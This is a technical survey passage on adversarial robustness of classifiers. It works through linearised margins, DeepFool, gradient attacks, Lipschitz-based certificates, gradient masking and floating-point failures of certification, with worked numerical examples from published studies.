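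The problem is that the classifier detects overall brightness and ignores the direction of the line. With four pixels, numbered down the first column and then down the second, a quadratic classifier can detect the direction:

f(x) = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃)

The score is 1 for vertical lines and −1 for horizontal ones. Adding the same amount to every pixel doesn't change the score, because the amount cancels in both brackets. The ℓ2 margin is 1/√2, or about 0.71, for any value of a. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to move half of one line pixel's brightness to another pixel, which leaves an image halfway between a vertical and a horizontal line.

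The theorem is much less informative for classifiers that make errors. For the linear classifier of digits in the table above, the distance between class means contributes only 0.14 to the limit, but a training error of 4.8% raises the limit to at least 0.33. The measured margin was 0.08. For aeroplanes and cars, the limit is at least 0.64 and the measured margin was 0.04, so the theorem cannot explain why that margin is so small.

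More flexible classifiers gave mixed results. On the digits, the average margin rose from 0.08 for the linear classifier to 0.32 for the best nonlinear one. On the photographs, no classifier had an average margin above 0.06, although the average distance to the nearest image of the other class was 0.39. Among convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across an image) with similar accuracy, a second layer improved robustness considerably, a third added little, and more filters per layer made almost no difference.

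The two explanations largely agree about linear classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues also thought linear models lack the capacity to resist adversarial perturbations, but they argued that deep networks have this capacity and that ordinary training fails to use it. Their results support this, since training a larger maxout network on adversarial examples reduced its error on such examples to 17.9%. A lack of flexibility is therefore not enough to explain why ordinary networks are vulnerable.

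Linearity alone does not explain why worst-case noise does more damage. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained for robustness had up to five times fewer linear regions than ordinary networks over the same distance, so the more robust networks were also more linear. The linear explanation still accounts well for how tiny changes add up, and the limit from class means shows why some tasks have no robust linear solution.

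### Do larger inputs make classifiers more vulnerable?

Random weights show most clearly that dimension alone can make a classifier fragile. Suppose each input coordinate has size about 1 and each weight is 1/√n or −1/√n, with a random sign. The score is typically about 1, because its terms mostly cancel. The absolute weights sum to √n, so the ℓ∞ margin is only about 1/√n. The ℓ2 margin is about 1, while the input's length is about √n.

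Similar results hold for untrained neural networks. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures with random initial weights, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows as √n. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a corresponding ℓ2 result for convolutional networks with two labels. If no input value exceeds 1 in size, a single gradient step whose length does not grow with n changes the label with probability at least 95%. For inputs whose values are mostly not close to zero, the step's length is about 1/√n of the input's length. No smaller order of magnitude is possible in general, because a random linear classifier already requires a perturbation of that size.

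The proof relies on the network being nearly linear close to the input. With high probability, the score is at most a constant A in absolute value, the gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2A/C. Moving that far against the gradient therefore lowers a positive score by at least (2A/C)(2C/3) = 4A/3, which is enough to make it negative. This makes Goodfellow and colleagues' mechanism rigorous, but only for networks with random weights. The theorem also requires a fixed number of layers, smooth activation functions and layers that do not widen too quickly.

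In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on three sets of images, using the same pictures at widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. The mean squared change per pixel needed to fool a network on 90% of images generally fell as the resolution rose. For two networks trained on adversarial examples of vegetable seeds, it fell about 6-fold and 30-fold between the lowest and highest resolutions.

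However, the number of inputs rose 39-fold over the same range, so the Euclidean (ℓ2) length of the perturbation increased from 1.7 to 4.6 in the first network and from 2.9 to 3.2 in the second. Larger images were easier to attack only in the sense that each pixel needed a smaller change.

Some theorems attribute this vulnerability to the geometry of high-dimensional space rather than to the classifier. They assume that each class is spread widely enough for most of its points to lie near any boundary. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that the fraction of the space occupied by real image classes shrinks at least exponentially with dimension. With their estimates, one such theorem gives a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example, which guarantees nothing. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues left open whether the effect of resolution comes from the data or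 from the design of the networks.

### When random changes do serious damage

Language models can be sensitive to random changes that no attacker has chosen. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on classification tasks, randomly changing the format of the prompts or adding typing errors and similar alterations that preserve the meaning. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% to 27% of its original value, depending on the model and the type of change. These averages overstate the typical damage, because they kept only tasks on which such changes had lowered accuracy by more than 1%.

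One reason is that random changes need not cancel in a nonlinear model. If a score is x₁² and noise adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability, the average score rises by 1. Zhou and colleagues call this average shift perturbation-induced bias. They bound the total change in a score, with high probability, by the largest such bias plus

cγ√(2n·ln(2k/φ))

Here c is the largest change to any coordinate, γ is the Lipschitz constant, k is the number of examples and φ is the permitted probability of failure. The √n resembles the result for random signs, but the comparison depends on the norm used to define γ. If γ is defined using Euclidean distance, no such perturbation can move the score by more than cγ√n, which is smaller than the bound. The bound improves on the worst case only if γ is defined using ℓ1 distance, for which the worst case is cγn.

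Score gaps were also used to certify individual prompts. A prompt passes if the correct answer's lead is larger than the expected shift plus an allowance for random variation, and passing guarantees the correct answer on at least 90% of the altered versions. Between 8% and 32% of prompts passed on average, depending on the model and the type of change. Subtracting an estimate of the shift from the scores raised this to between 14% and 64%, usually with some loss of accuracy on unaltered prompts.

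Zhou and colleagues attribute the damage partly to low dimension. The models' internal representations have thousands of coordinates, but for each task they varied mainly along four or five directions. If the noise is confined to five directions, the √n advantage of worst-case noise over random noise is only √5, or about 2.2.

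## How does the Jacobian extend the rule to nonlinear classifiers?

A linear classifier has the same weights everywhere, so one matrix determines both how far the scores move and where the decision boundary lies. The Jacobian of a nonlinear classifier changes from point to point. Its average along the path between two inputs gives the exact change in the scores. Its value at a single input gives an estimate of the margin, which may be too high or too low. An upper limit on its size throughout a region gives a certificate, a distance within which no perturbation can change the label.

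Suppose, for example, that label A has score x₁² and label B has score 4x₂. The Jacobian has rows (2x₁, 0) and (0, 4), and the decision boundary is the parabola x₁² = 4x₂. At (5, 2) the scores are 25 and 8, so the classifier predicts A with a score gap of 17. The nearest point on the parabola is about (3.42, 2.92), so the true ℓ2 margin is 1.830.

### The exact change in the scores

Sokolić and colleagues start from an identity that holds for any two inputs x and x′:

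f(x′) − f(x) = J̄(x′ − x)

Here J̄ is the average of the Jacobian along the straight line from x to x′. To prove the identity, let F(t) = f(x + t(x′ − x)), so that F(0) = f(x) and F(1) = f(x′). By the chain rule, the derivative of F at t is J(x + t(x′ − x)) multiplied by x′ − x. Integrating it from t = 0 to t = 1 gives f(x′) − f(x). Since x′ − x does not depend on t, we can take it outside the integral, and the result is J̄ multiplied by x′ − x.

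In the example, moving from (5, 2) to (1, 2) lowers A's score from 25 to 1. The derivative 2x₁ falls steadily from 10 to 2, so its average is 6, and 6 × (−4) gives the correct change of −24. Using only the Jacobian at the starting point would give 10 × (−4) = −40.

Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, and so have a kink at zero, where they have no derivative. The identity still holds for these networks. A line usually meets the kinks at isolated points, which do not affect an integral. If it runs along a kink, the unit's input stays at zero and its output does not change.

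The average is necessary because there may be no single point on the line whose Jacobian gives the whole change. Suppose the two scores are t² and t³, and t goes from 0 to 1. Both scores rise by 1, but the first has a derivative of 1 only at t = 0.5, and the second only at t ≈ 0.577.

The identity leads directly to a limit on output distance. A matrix stretches a vector by at most its spectral norm, and the norm of an average is at most the largest norm in it, so

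‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ (largest ‖J‖₂ on the line) × ‖x′ − x‖₂

For the move from (5, 2) to (1, 2), the output distance is 24 and the limit is 10 × 4 = 40. The limit can be much looser when the derivatives along the line cancel. For example, moving from x₁ = −1 to x₁ = 1 leaves x₁² unchanged, although its derivative reaches a magnitude of 2 at both ends.

### Estimating the margin from one Jacobian

The identity does not give the margin directly, because the average Jacobian depends on the endpoint, and the nearest boundary point is what we are trying to find. The simplest solution is to assume that the Jacobian keeps the value it has at x. The formula for a linear classifier then gives the linearised margin:

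min over j ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_j(x))/‖∇f_y(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖∗

Here y is the predicted label, and ∇f_y(x) is the row of the Jacobian for label y. At (5, 2) the gradient of the score gap is (10, −4), whose length is 10.77, so the linearised margin is 17/10.77 = 1.578. This is 14% smaller than the true margin.

The linearised margin can also overestimate the true margin. At (1, 2) the scores are 1 and 8, so the classifier predicts B with a gap of 7. The gradient of the gap has length √20, which gives a linearised margin of 7/√20, or 1.565. The nearest boundary point is (2, 1), so the true margin is √2, or 1.414. The gap falls faster and faster on the way to that point because x₁ rises from 1 to 2. On the way from (5, 2) to the boundary, x₁ decreases, so the gap falls more slowly than the starting gradient predicts.

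### How DeepFool repeats the estimate

DeepFool, the attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, corrects the estimate by recomputing the Jacobian after each step. With two labels, it works as follows:

1. Compute the score gap g and its gradient ∇g at the current point.
2. Move by −g∇g/‖∇g‖₂², which would reach the boundary exactly if the classifier were linear.
3. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, repeat from the new point.

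Starting from (5, 2), the steps quickly become very small.

| Steps taken | Current point | Score gap | Gradient of the gap | Length of next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 2) | 17 | (10, −4) | 1.578 |
| 1 | (3.534, 2.586) | 2.148 | (7.07, −4) | 0.264 |
| 2 | (3.304, 2.716) | 0.053 | (6.61, −4) | 0.007 |
| 3 | (3.298, 2.720) | 0.00003 | (6.60, −4) | less than 0.00001 |

The first step has the length of the linearised margin. After three steps the total perturbation has length 1.848, about 1% more than the true margin. The gap approaches zero but never becomes negative, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the final perturbation by 2%. The lengthened perturbation has length 1.885 and changes the label to B.

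With two labels, this procedure is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. With more labels, DeepFool computes a gap and a gradient for every rival label and moves towards the nearest linearised boundary, so the boundary it moves towards can change between steps.

Like any successful attack, DeepFool gives an upper bound on the margin. The bound may not be tight, because each step moves toward the boundary nearest to the current point, whereas the margin is the distance from the original input to its nearest boundary.

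Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on six image networks, and it usually needed fewer than three steps. The average perturbation ranged from 20% of the image's Euclidean length for a small digit classifier to 0.19% for GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier. On the four smaller networks, the search method of Szegedy and colleagues found slightly larger perturbations and took over 30 times as long.

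On the same four networks, the fast gradient sign method needed perturbations 3.5 to 5 times as long as DeepFool's. Part of that difference comes from the choice of norm, because the fast gradient sign method is designed for ℓ∞. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both attacks in ℓ∞, the ratio was between about 2 and 3. In the comparison, the fast gradient sign method also used a single perturbation size for all images, whereas DeepFool adapts the size to each image.

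### A lower bound on the estimate

Jakubovitz and Giryes simplify the linearised margin so that it depends on the size of the whole Jacobian. The earlier argument about the rows of a weight matrix also applies to the rows of the Jacobian, so for ℓ2 perturbations the denominator of the linearised margin is at most √2‖J(x)‖_F for every rival. This gives

linearised margin ≥ (score gap)/(√2‖J(x)‖_F)

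This is a lower bound on the linearised margin, not the true margin. Jakubovitz and Giryes state it for the "first order approximation" of the smallest successful perturbation, but readers can easily mistake it for a certificate of robustness.

The bound can be much larger than the true margin. For example, a classifier with one input x might have scores 1 − x² and x² − 1. At x = 0.1 the score gap is 1.98 and the derivatives are −0.2 and 0.2, so the bound is 1.98/0.4 = 4.95. The label changes at x = 1, so the true margin is only 0.9. The bound is more than five times too large because the scores are almost flat at x = 0.1 and become steeper further out.

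The bound still gives a reason to penalise large Jacobians during training, as Jakubovitz and Giryes do. To guarantee anything about the true margin, we also need to know how the Jacobian changes between x and the boundary.

### Lower bounds on the true margin

Sokolić and colleagues use the averaged Jacobian to bound the true margin. Let d be the ℓ2 margin at x, let x∗ be the nearest boundary point, and let j be the label that ties with the predicted label y there. Let g be the score gap at x. The lead of y over j is at least g at x and zero at x∗. If e is the vector with 1 for label y, −1 for label j and 0 elsewhere, then

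g ≤ e·J̄(x − x∗) ≤ √2‖J̄‖₂d

because e has length √2. The line from x to x∗ lies inside the ball of radius d around x, so the norm of J̄ is at most the largest norm of the Jacobian in that ball. Rearranging gives the first of four bounds, each with a larger denominator than the one before:

1. d ≥ g/(√2 × the largest ‖J‖₂ within distance d of x)
2. d ≥ g/(√2 × the largest ‖J‖₂ over a convex set that contains all possible inputs)
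3. d ≥ g/(√2 × the product of the layers' spectral norms)
4. d ≥ g/(√2 × the product of the layers' Frobenius norms)

As the linear case showed, the paper multiplies the score gap by √2 where it should divide by √2. The error matters even for the simplest classifier, f(x) = x with two inputs. At (1, 0) the scores are 1 and 0 and the Jacobian has spectral norm 1, so the printed bound is 1.414. But the boundary x₁ = x₂ is only 0.707 away, which is the value the corrected bound gives.

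The error seems to be only in the text. Sokolić and colleagues report that the smallest scaled gap on the training data was close to √2 in some of their networks, but the axis of the corresponding plot ends at 0.8. These networks end in a softmax, so the gap between their outputs cannot exceed 1. Dividing that gap by √2 gives at most 0.707, which fits the plot.

The paper also makes a mistake in the conditions it derives for training. To guarantee a margin larger than γ, the largest Jacobian norm must be smaller than o/γ, where o is the scaled score gap. The paper prints γ·o instead, so the condition gets looser as the required margin grows, when it should get stricter. With o = 1 and a required margin of 2, for example, the norm must be below 0.5, but the printed condition allows anything below 2.

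The tightest of the four bounds on the margin is circular, because we need to know the margin to choose which ball to search. Sokolić and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compute this bound, and use it only as a reason to keep the Jacobian small near the training points.

### Choosing the size of the region

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, avoid the circularity by choosing the radius R of the ball themselves. For each rival j, they find the largest value of ‖∇f_y − ∇f_j‖∗ within distance R of x. They call this the local cross-Lipschitz constant, and it limits how fast the lead over that rival can shrink. No perturbation smaller than both R and

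min over j ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_j(x))/(local cross-Lipschitz constant)

can change the label. A perturbation that stays inside the ball cannot close any gap faster than its constant allows, and we claim nothing about perturbations that leave the ball.

Every choice of R gives a valid certificate, so we can use the largest. At (5, 2) in the example, the steepest gradient of the gap within distance R is (2(5 + R), −4). Setting R = 0.5 certifies only 0.5, because the certificate cannot exceed the ball's radius. Setting R = 3 certifies 1.031, because the larger ball includes points where the gap is much steeper. The best choice is R = 1.288, where the ball's radius equals the quotient.

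This certificate is never smaller than the circular bound, even when the true margin is known. Setting R to that margin gives a result at least as large as the circular bound, and the best R does at least as well. For linear classifiers, the certificate equals the margin.

A limit on how fast the Jacobian changes can also turn an estimate from one point into a certificate. *Neural Expansion* (2026), a paper on how networks generalise, does this for a single direction v. If the total error in the linear prediction of the scores stays below δ along v, the label cannot change within a distance (g − δ)/‖J(x)v‖₁ of x in that direction.

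A bound that holds in every direction follows if the gradient of the gap changes by at most M per unit of distance. After a perturbation of length s, the gap is at least g − s‖∇g‖₂ − Ms²/2, so the label cannot change while this expression is positive. In the example M = 2, which gives a certified radius of 1.397 at (5, 2). At (1, 2) the certified radius is 1.228, below the true margin of 1.414 that the linearised margin overestimated.

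| Quantity at (5, 2) | Value | Relation to the true margin |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, lengthened by 2% | 1.885 | Upper bound |
| True ℓ2 margin | 1.830 | Exact |
| Linearised margin | 1.578 | Estimate only |
| Gradient at the point, with a limit on its change | 1.397 | Certificate |
| Cross-Lipschitz constant, best R | 1.288 | Certificate |
| √2 × spectral norm, best R | 1.001 | Certificate |
| √2 × spectral norm within the true margin | 0.880 | Lower bound, but circular |
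| √2 × spectral norm for all x₁ from 0 to 10 | 0.601 | Certificate |

The difficulty is finding the largest gradient in a ball. Hein and Andriushchenko do this for support vector machines, similar methods, and networks with one hidden layer. In such a network, the squared length of ∇f_y − ∇f_j is a sum over pairs of hidden units. Each term is a constant set by the weights, times the slopes of the two units' activation functions.

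The method uses an activation function whose slope increases with its input. Within distance R, the input to a unit with weights u can rise or fall by at most R‖u‖₂, which limits its slope from above and below. Using the largest possible slopes in the positive terms and the smallest in the negative terms gives a valid upper limit, but it is usually too large because there may be no single point in the ball with all of these slopes. The same approach works in principle for deeper networks, but the amount of computation grows rapidly because it has to follow almost every path through the network.

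One can also estimate the largest gradient from a sample of points. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) proves a similar guarantee and estimates the local constant with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. But the guarantee requires an upper limit on the constant, and an estimate can be too low, so such approximations cannot certify robustness, as Tsuzuku and colleagues point out.

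### Bounding the Jacobian layer by layer

The upper limit that takes the least computation comes from the chain rule. In a network of simple layers, the Jacobian is a product of weight matrices and diagonal matrices of activation-function slopes. These slopes are at most 1 for ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent, and at most 1/4 for the sigmoid. The spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms, so multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a Lipschitz constant that holds for every input.

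Tsuzuku and colleagues extend this to more complicated networks with rules for combining constants. If two parts of a network have constants L₁ and L₂, applying one after the other gives L₁L₂, adding their outputs gives L₁ + L₂, and placing their outputs side by side gives √(L₁² + L₂²). A residual block, which adds its input to the result of its layers, therefore has constant 1 + L. The constant grows quickly as blocks are stacked, and sixteen blocks with L = 0.5 give 1.5¹⁶, or about 657.

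The product of the layers' norms can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the norms is 100.

Using Frobenius norms makes this worse. Sokolić and colleagues consider square weight matrices with orthonormal rows, which preserve all lengths. Each matrix has a spectral norm of 1, but its Frobenius norm is the square root of its width. For three such layers of width 784, the product of the spectral norms is 1 and the product of the Frobenius norms is 21,952.

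Tsuzuku and colleagues measured where the certificate's looseness comes from in a small convolutional network for 28-by-28-pixel images. They compared four quantities, ranging from the certificate to the size of DeepFool's perturbations.

| Source of looseness | Ordinary training | Trained for certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the layers' constants instead of using the true global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
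| Using the global constant instead of a local one | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Dividing by the local constant instead of running an attack | 1.82 | 1.15 |

The true constants could not be computed, so the steepest gradients found stand in for them. The factor of 39.9 may therefore be somewhat too high. It still shows that multiplying the layers' constants caused most of the loss in the ordinary network.

Hein and Andriushchenko give a different reason for preferring local bounds. They argue that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them, so the sharp transitions would determine any global constant. Their local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than the global bounds of Szegedy and colleagues. But those global bounds were products over layers, so the comparison does not show how much of the reduction came from working locally.

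### Training networks for large certificates

Because ordinary training leaves the layer bound so loose, Tsuzuku and colleagues include the bound in training. Their method, Lipschitz-margin training, computes the network's constant L at each step and adds √2cL to the score of every wrong label before computing the loss. The correct label then has the highest score only if its original lead was more than √2cL, the gap needed to certify a radius of c. Training can meet this requirement by increasing the score gap or by reducing L.

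On the small network, this raised the median certificate from 0.012 to 1.02. The new network's median guaranteed margin was therefore larger than the median perturbation that DeepFool found for the ordinary network, which was 0.97.

The method had less success with a 16-layer residual network trained on photographs of house numbers. The median certificate on the test images was above 0.029, and accuracy on unaltered images was 96.4%, against 98.3% with ordinary weight decay. After Tsuzuku and colleagues changed some of the layers and set a larger target radius, the median certificate exceeded 0.08, but accuracy fell to 86%.

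*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) surveys more recent work on networks built so that every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which gives the whole network the same bound. The certificate is then the score gap divided by √2, so computing it requires only the scores.

Designers can enforce this limit in several ways. They can add a penalty that pushes each weight matrix towards orthogonality without making it exactly orthogonal. They can compute the weights from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ for any square matrix θ. Or they can start with orthogonal weights and change them only in ways that keep them orthogonal.

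A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still have tiny certificates if its scores barely differ, so training must also increase the score gaps. With two labels, the score difference would ideally have a gradient of length exactly 1 between each input and the boundary. It would then equal the distance to the boundary, as it does for a linear classifier whose weight vector has length 1. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to come close to this, which they call signed distance classifiers.

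### Norms, transformers and rounding errors

The factor √2 applies only to Euclidean distance. Brau and colleagues give the general certificate

(score gap)/(2^(1/q)L), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here L is a Lipschitz constant with both inputs and scores measured in the ℓp norm. The factor is 2 for ℓ∞, because the leading score can fall while the competing score rises by the same amount. It is 1 for ℓ1, because that norm adds the two changes together. For the linear classifier with scores 3x₁ and 4x₂, L is 4 in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. At (5, 2) the certificates are 0.875 for ℓ∞, 1.237 for ℓ2 and 1.75 for ℓ1, compared with true margins of 1, 1.4 and 1.75.

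Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so their derivatives can grow without limit as the input grows. A constant exists for any bounded set of inputs, but it may be very large. Researchers have designed attention layers that avoid this problem, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

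A certificate also does not show whether the prediction is correct. If the network misclassifies an image, the certificate guarantees the same wrong prediction for nearby inputs. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the fraction of test points that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. *LiST* (2026) notes that the true accuracy under the worst perturbation lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under an attack. When these two are close, we know the true value approximately without computing exact margins.

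All of these certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for inputs where rounding breaks the guarantee. In three ordinarily trained image networks, he found pairs of inputs that violated it, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. He found no violations when he searched around the certified test images at the radii researchers normally use.

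An attacker who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier, then cancelled the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing and does not affect the Lipschitz constant, but in practice it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network still classified 98.3% of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius that the network labelled differently. Similar changes to a network for small colour photographs produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

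Rounding can change the scores by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network that runs on the computer has no Lipschitz constant, and using a larger constant cannot solve this problem. Murray calculates how far rounding could move the scores anywhere within the radius, and requires the score gap to cover that error as well as the change that the Lipschitz constant allows. His method rejected every certificate that the search had shown to be false.

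## How closely do linearised estimates match the true input margin?

The linearised margin equals the true margin if the score gap keeps falling at its starting rate all the way to the decision boundary. In a nonlinear classifier the rate changes, so the estimate can be too large or too small by any factor.

Suppose a classifier has one input x, and predicts one label when its score f(x) is positive and the other when f(x) is negative. Each of the three scores below is zero only at x = 0, so the true margin at x = 1 is 1 in every case.

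| Score | Value at x = 1 | Slope at x = 1 | Linearised margin | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh(5x) | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | about 1,100 | 1 |
| x³ | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) curve is almost flat at x = 1, so a straight line drawn from there with the same slope reaches zero about 1,100 units away. The cubic is steeper at x = 1 than anywhere between that point and the boundary, so its estimate is too small. With one input, the linearised margin is the true margin multiplied by the average slope on the way to the boundary and divided by the slope at the starting point. The average slope is about 1 for both curves, so their estimates differ because of the starting slope.

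With several inputs, the gradient can also point well away from the nearest point where the score is zero. Take the score 1 − 0.1x₁ − x₂² at the point (0, 0). The gradient there is (−0.1, 0), so the linearised margin is 10. The score is linear along the x₁ axis and reaches zero at (10, 0), as the estimate predicts. But the score is also zero at (0, 1), and the true margin is just under 1. DeepFool would follow the gradient to (10, 0) and return a perturbation of length 10.2 after its 2% extension. Starting from (0, 0.1) avoids the problem, because the gradient there is (−0.1, −0.2) and the score is more sensitive to x₂ than to x₁. This is one reason many attacks start from several random points near the input.

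### Saturation and gradient masking

The tanh example arises when a softmax follows a linear classifier. If the score gap between two labels is 10x, their softmax probabilities differ by tanh(5x). At x = 1, the linearised margin computed from the scores is 10/10 = 1, which is correct, while the one computed from the probabilities is 1,100. If the score gap is 20x instead, the boundary stays in the same place, but the estimate from the probabilities rises to about 12 million.

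A function is saturated where it has levelled off like this. Computing the estimate from the scores avoids saturation in the softmax, but hidden units can also saturate, and no simple change of output prevents that.

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, encountered saturation when using the fast gradient sign method to find points close to a boundary. This attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so small values don't affect it until the computer rounds them to zero, leaving no direction to follow. In networks trained long past the lowest test loss, points far from the boundary increasingly had tiny gradients, many of which were rounded to zero. Burfitt and colleagues recommend a different attack for such regions.

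Gradient masking causes the same problem in defended networks. A defence masks gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker without moving the boundary away from the data. The network then appears robust because gradient attacks fail and linearised margins are large, but an attacker who finds adversarial directions without using its gradients can still fool it. Rescaling the scores before a softmax, as described above, is a simple example. A large linearised margin that comes from a tiny gradient is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

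### How much error curvature allows

A limit on how fast the gradient changes also limits the error of the linearised margin. Let f be the score gap at x and g its gradient, and suppose the gradient changes by at most β per unit of Euclidean distance. After a fraction t of a perturbation of length s, the gradient differs from g by at most βts, which gives the lower limit on the final gap from the previous section:

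f − s‖g‖ − βs²/2

Setting this to zero and solving for s gives the certificate

(−‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + 2βf))/β

When f, ‖g‖ and β are all 1, the certificate is √3 − 1, or about 0.73, while the linearised margin is 1. No larger radius is safe in general, because a gap that falls as 1 − s − s²/2 satisfies all three conditions and reaches zero at s = √3 − 1.

Curvature can also make the true margin larger than the estimate. A step of length s directly against the gradient leaves a gap of at most f − s‖g‖ + βs²/2. If 2βf is at most ‖g‖², this reaches zero, so the margin is at most

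(‖g‖ − √(‖g‖² − 2βf))/β

The relative error therefore depends on a single number, βf/‖g‖².

| βf/‖g‖² | Lowest possible margin, as a multiple of the linearised margin | Highest possible margin, as a multiple of the linearised margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.73 | No limit |
| 10 | 0.36 | No limit |

The estimate is accurate when the gap is small, the gradient is steep and the curvature is low. The gap approaches zero near the boundary, so the estimate improves there unless the gradient also vanishes. This is why DeepFool's later steps in the earlier example were so accurate.

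The certificate is below the true margin in all the examples above. It is 0.32 for tanh(5x), where β is 19.2, and 0.95 for the score with two inputs, where β is 2. For x³, whose curvature grows without limit, β only has to bound the curvature within the certified distance, and the certificate is 0.25. With more than two labels, the certificate is the smallest value over all the rival labels.

The main difficulty is finding β, because an estimate from sampled points gives no guaranteed bound, just as with Lipschitz constants. For networks with ReLU units, no finite β holds across a kink, because the gradient jumps there. The linearised estimate is exact if the ball whose radius is the linearised margin lies within one linear region, but adversarial perturbations usually cross many regions, as Sotoudeh and Thakur found.

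### Linear predictions in trained networks

In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared linear predictions with attacks on 42 pretrained image networks, each with a newly trained linear last layer. They used 994 photographs from 100 classes and ℓ2 perturbations of at most 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

For each correctly classified image, they first used the starting gradient to predict how far the gap to the runner-up label could fall. They then took one step of the full length against the gradient and measured the actual fall. Finally, they ran projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and moves the perturbation back within the size limit whenever a step takes it outside.

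The shortfall and the drift express the errors as fractions of the predicted fall in the gap. Suppose the predicted fall is 10. If one step lowers the gap by 6, the shortfall is 0.4. If PGD lowers it by 11, which is 5 more than the single step, the drift is 0.5. The total fall under PGD is then 1 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.1 times the prediction. PGD closes the gap if the linearised margin divided by the size limit is no larger than this multiple.

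The single step lowered the gap by more than predicted in only 2,741 of 39,172 cases (7%), so the linear prediction usually overestimated the effect of moving along the gradient. PGD found other directions that lowered the gap more, as in the example with x₂ above, but in some networks it needed many steps to find them. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, 60.1% of the correctly classified images survived 10 steps but only 8.4% survived 200. At least 91.6% of those images therefore had margins no larger than 0.25, though the 10-step attack showed this for only about 40%. For DINO ViT-S/16, another transformer, the survival rate fell by only 2 percentage points between the two attacks.

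The median drift after 10 steps predicted well which networks would lose the most under 200 steps, with a correlation of 0.811, while the share of images that survived 10 steps had almost no predictive value, with a rank correlation of −0.006.

A linear prediction can also be right by accident, when a large shortfall and a large drift cancel. Huang and colleagues studied one transformer on images with linearised margins between one and four times the size limit. They looked at the images for which the 10-step attack's reduction in the gap was within 10% of the prediction. Of these, 91.7% survived 200 steps when the shortfall and drift were both small, but only 33.3% did when both were large. Agreement between a linear estimate and a short attack is therefore not enough to show that a network is nearly linear around an image.

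Researchers have also tried to make networks more linear. In 2019 Qin and colleagues penalised the difference between the loss and its linear approximation near each input during training, and Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues penalised the curvature of the loss. Huang and colleagues retested the linearity penalty by fine-tuning two transformers. In ViT-B/16 the share of images surviving 50 steps rose by 27.9 percentage points. The median drift fell by 0.49, while the linearised margin hardly changed. In Swin-B the drift fell more, by 1.02, but the linearised margin also fell, by 0.60 times the size limit, and survival rose by only 7.5 points. Making a network more linear makes the estimate more reliable but does not by itself move the boundary further from the input.

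Four networks trained for robustness lost no images between 10 and 200 steps. Their median linearised margins exceeded those of matching ordinary networks by 4 to 39 times the size limit, so a limit of 0.25 was too small to test how accurate the estimates were.

### Measuring the margin from above and below

For large networks, researchers can only bound the margin, using attacks for an upper bound and verification for a lower bound. A verifier takes an input and a radius and tries to prove that no perturbation within that radius changes the label. Repeating this for several radii finds the largest one it can certify.

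Exact verifiers cannot handle large networks, so faster ones replace the network with a simpler description that covers every output the network could produce, and possibly some it could not. Interval bound propagation, for example, computes a range for each unit from the ranges in the previous layer. If x lies between −1 and 1, the method gives x − x a range from −2 to 2, although it is always 0, because it treats the two terms as if they could vary separately. This excess width builds up over many layers. When a fast verifier fails to certify an input, the input may be fragile or the description may be too loose.

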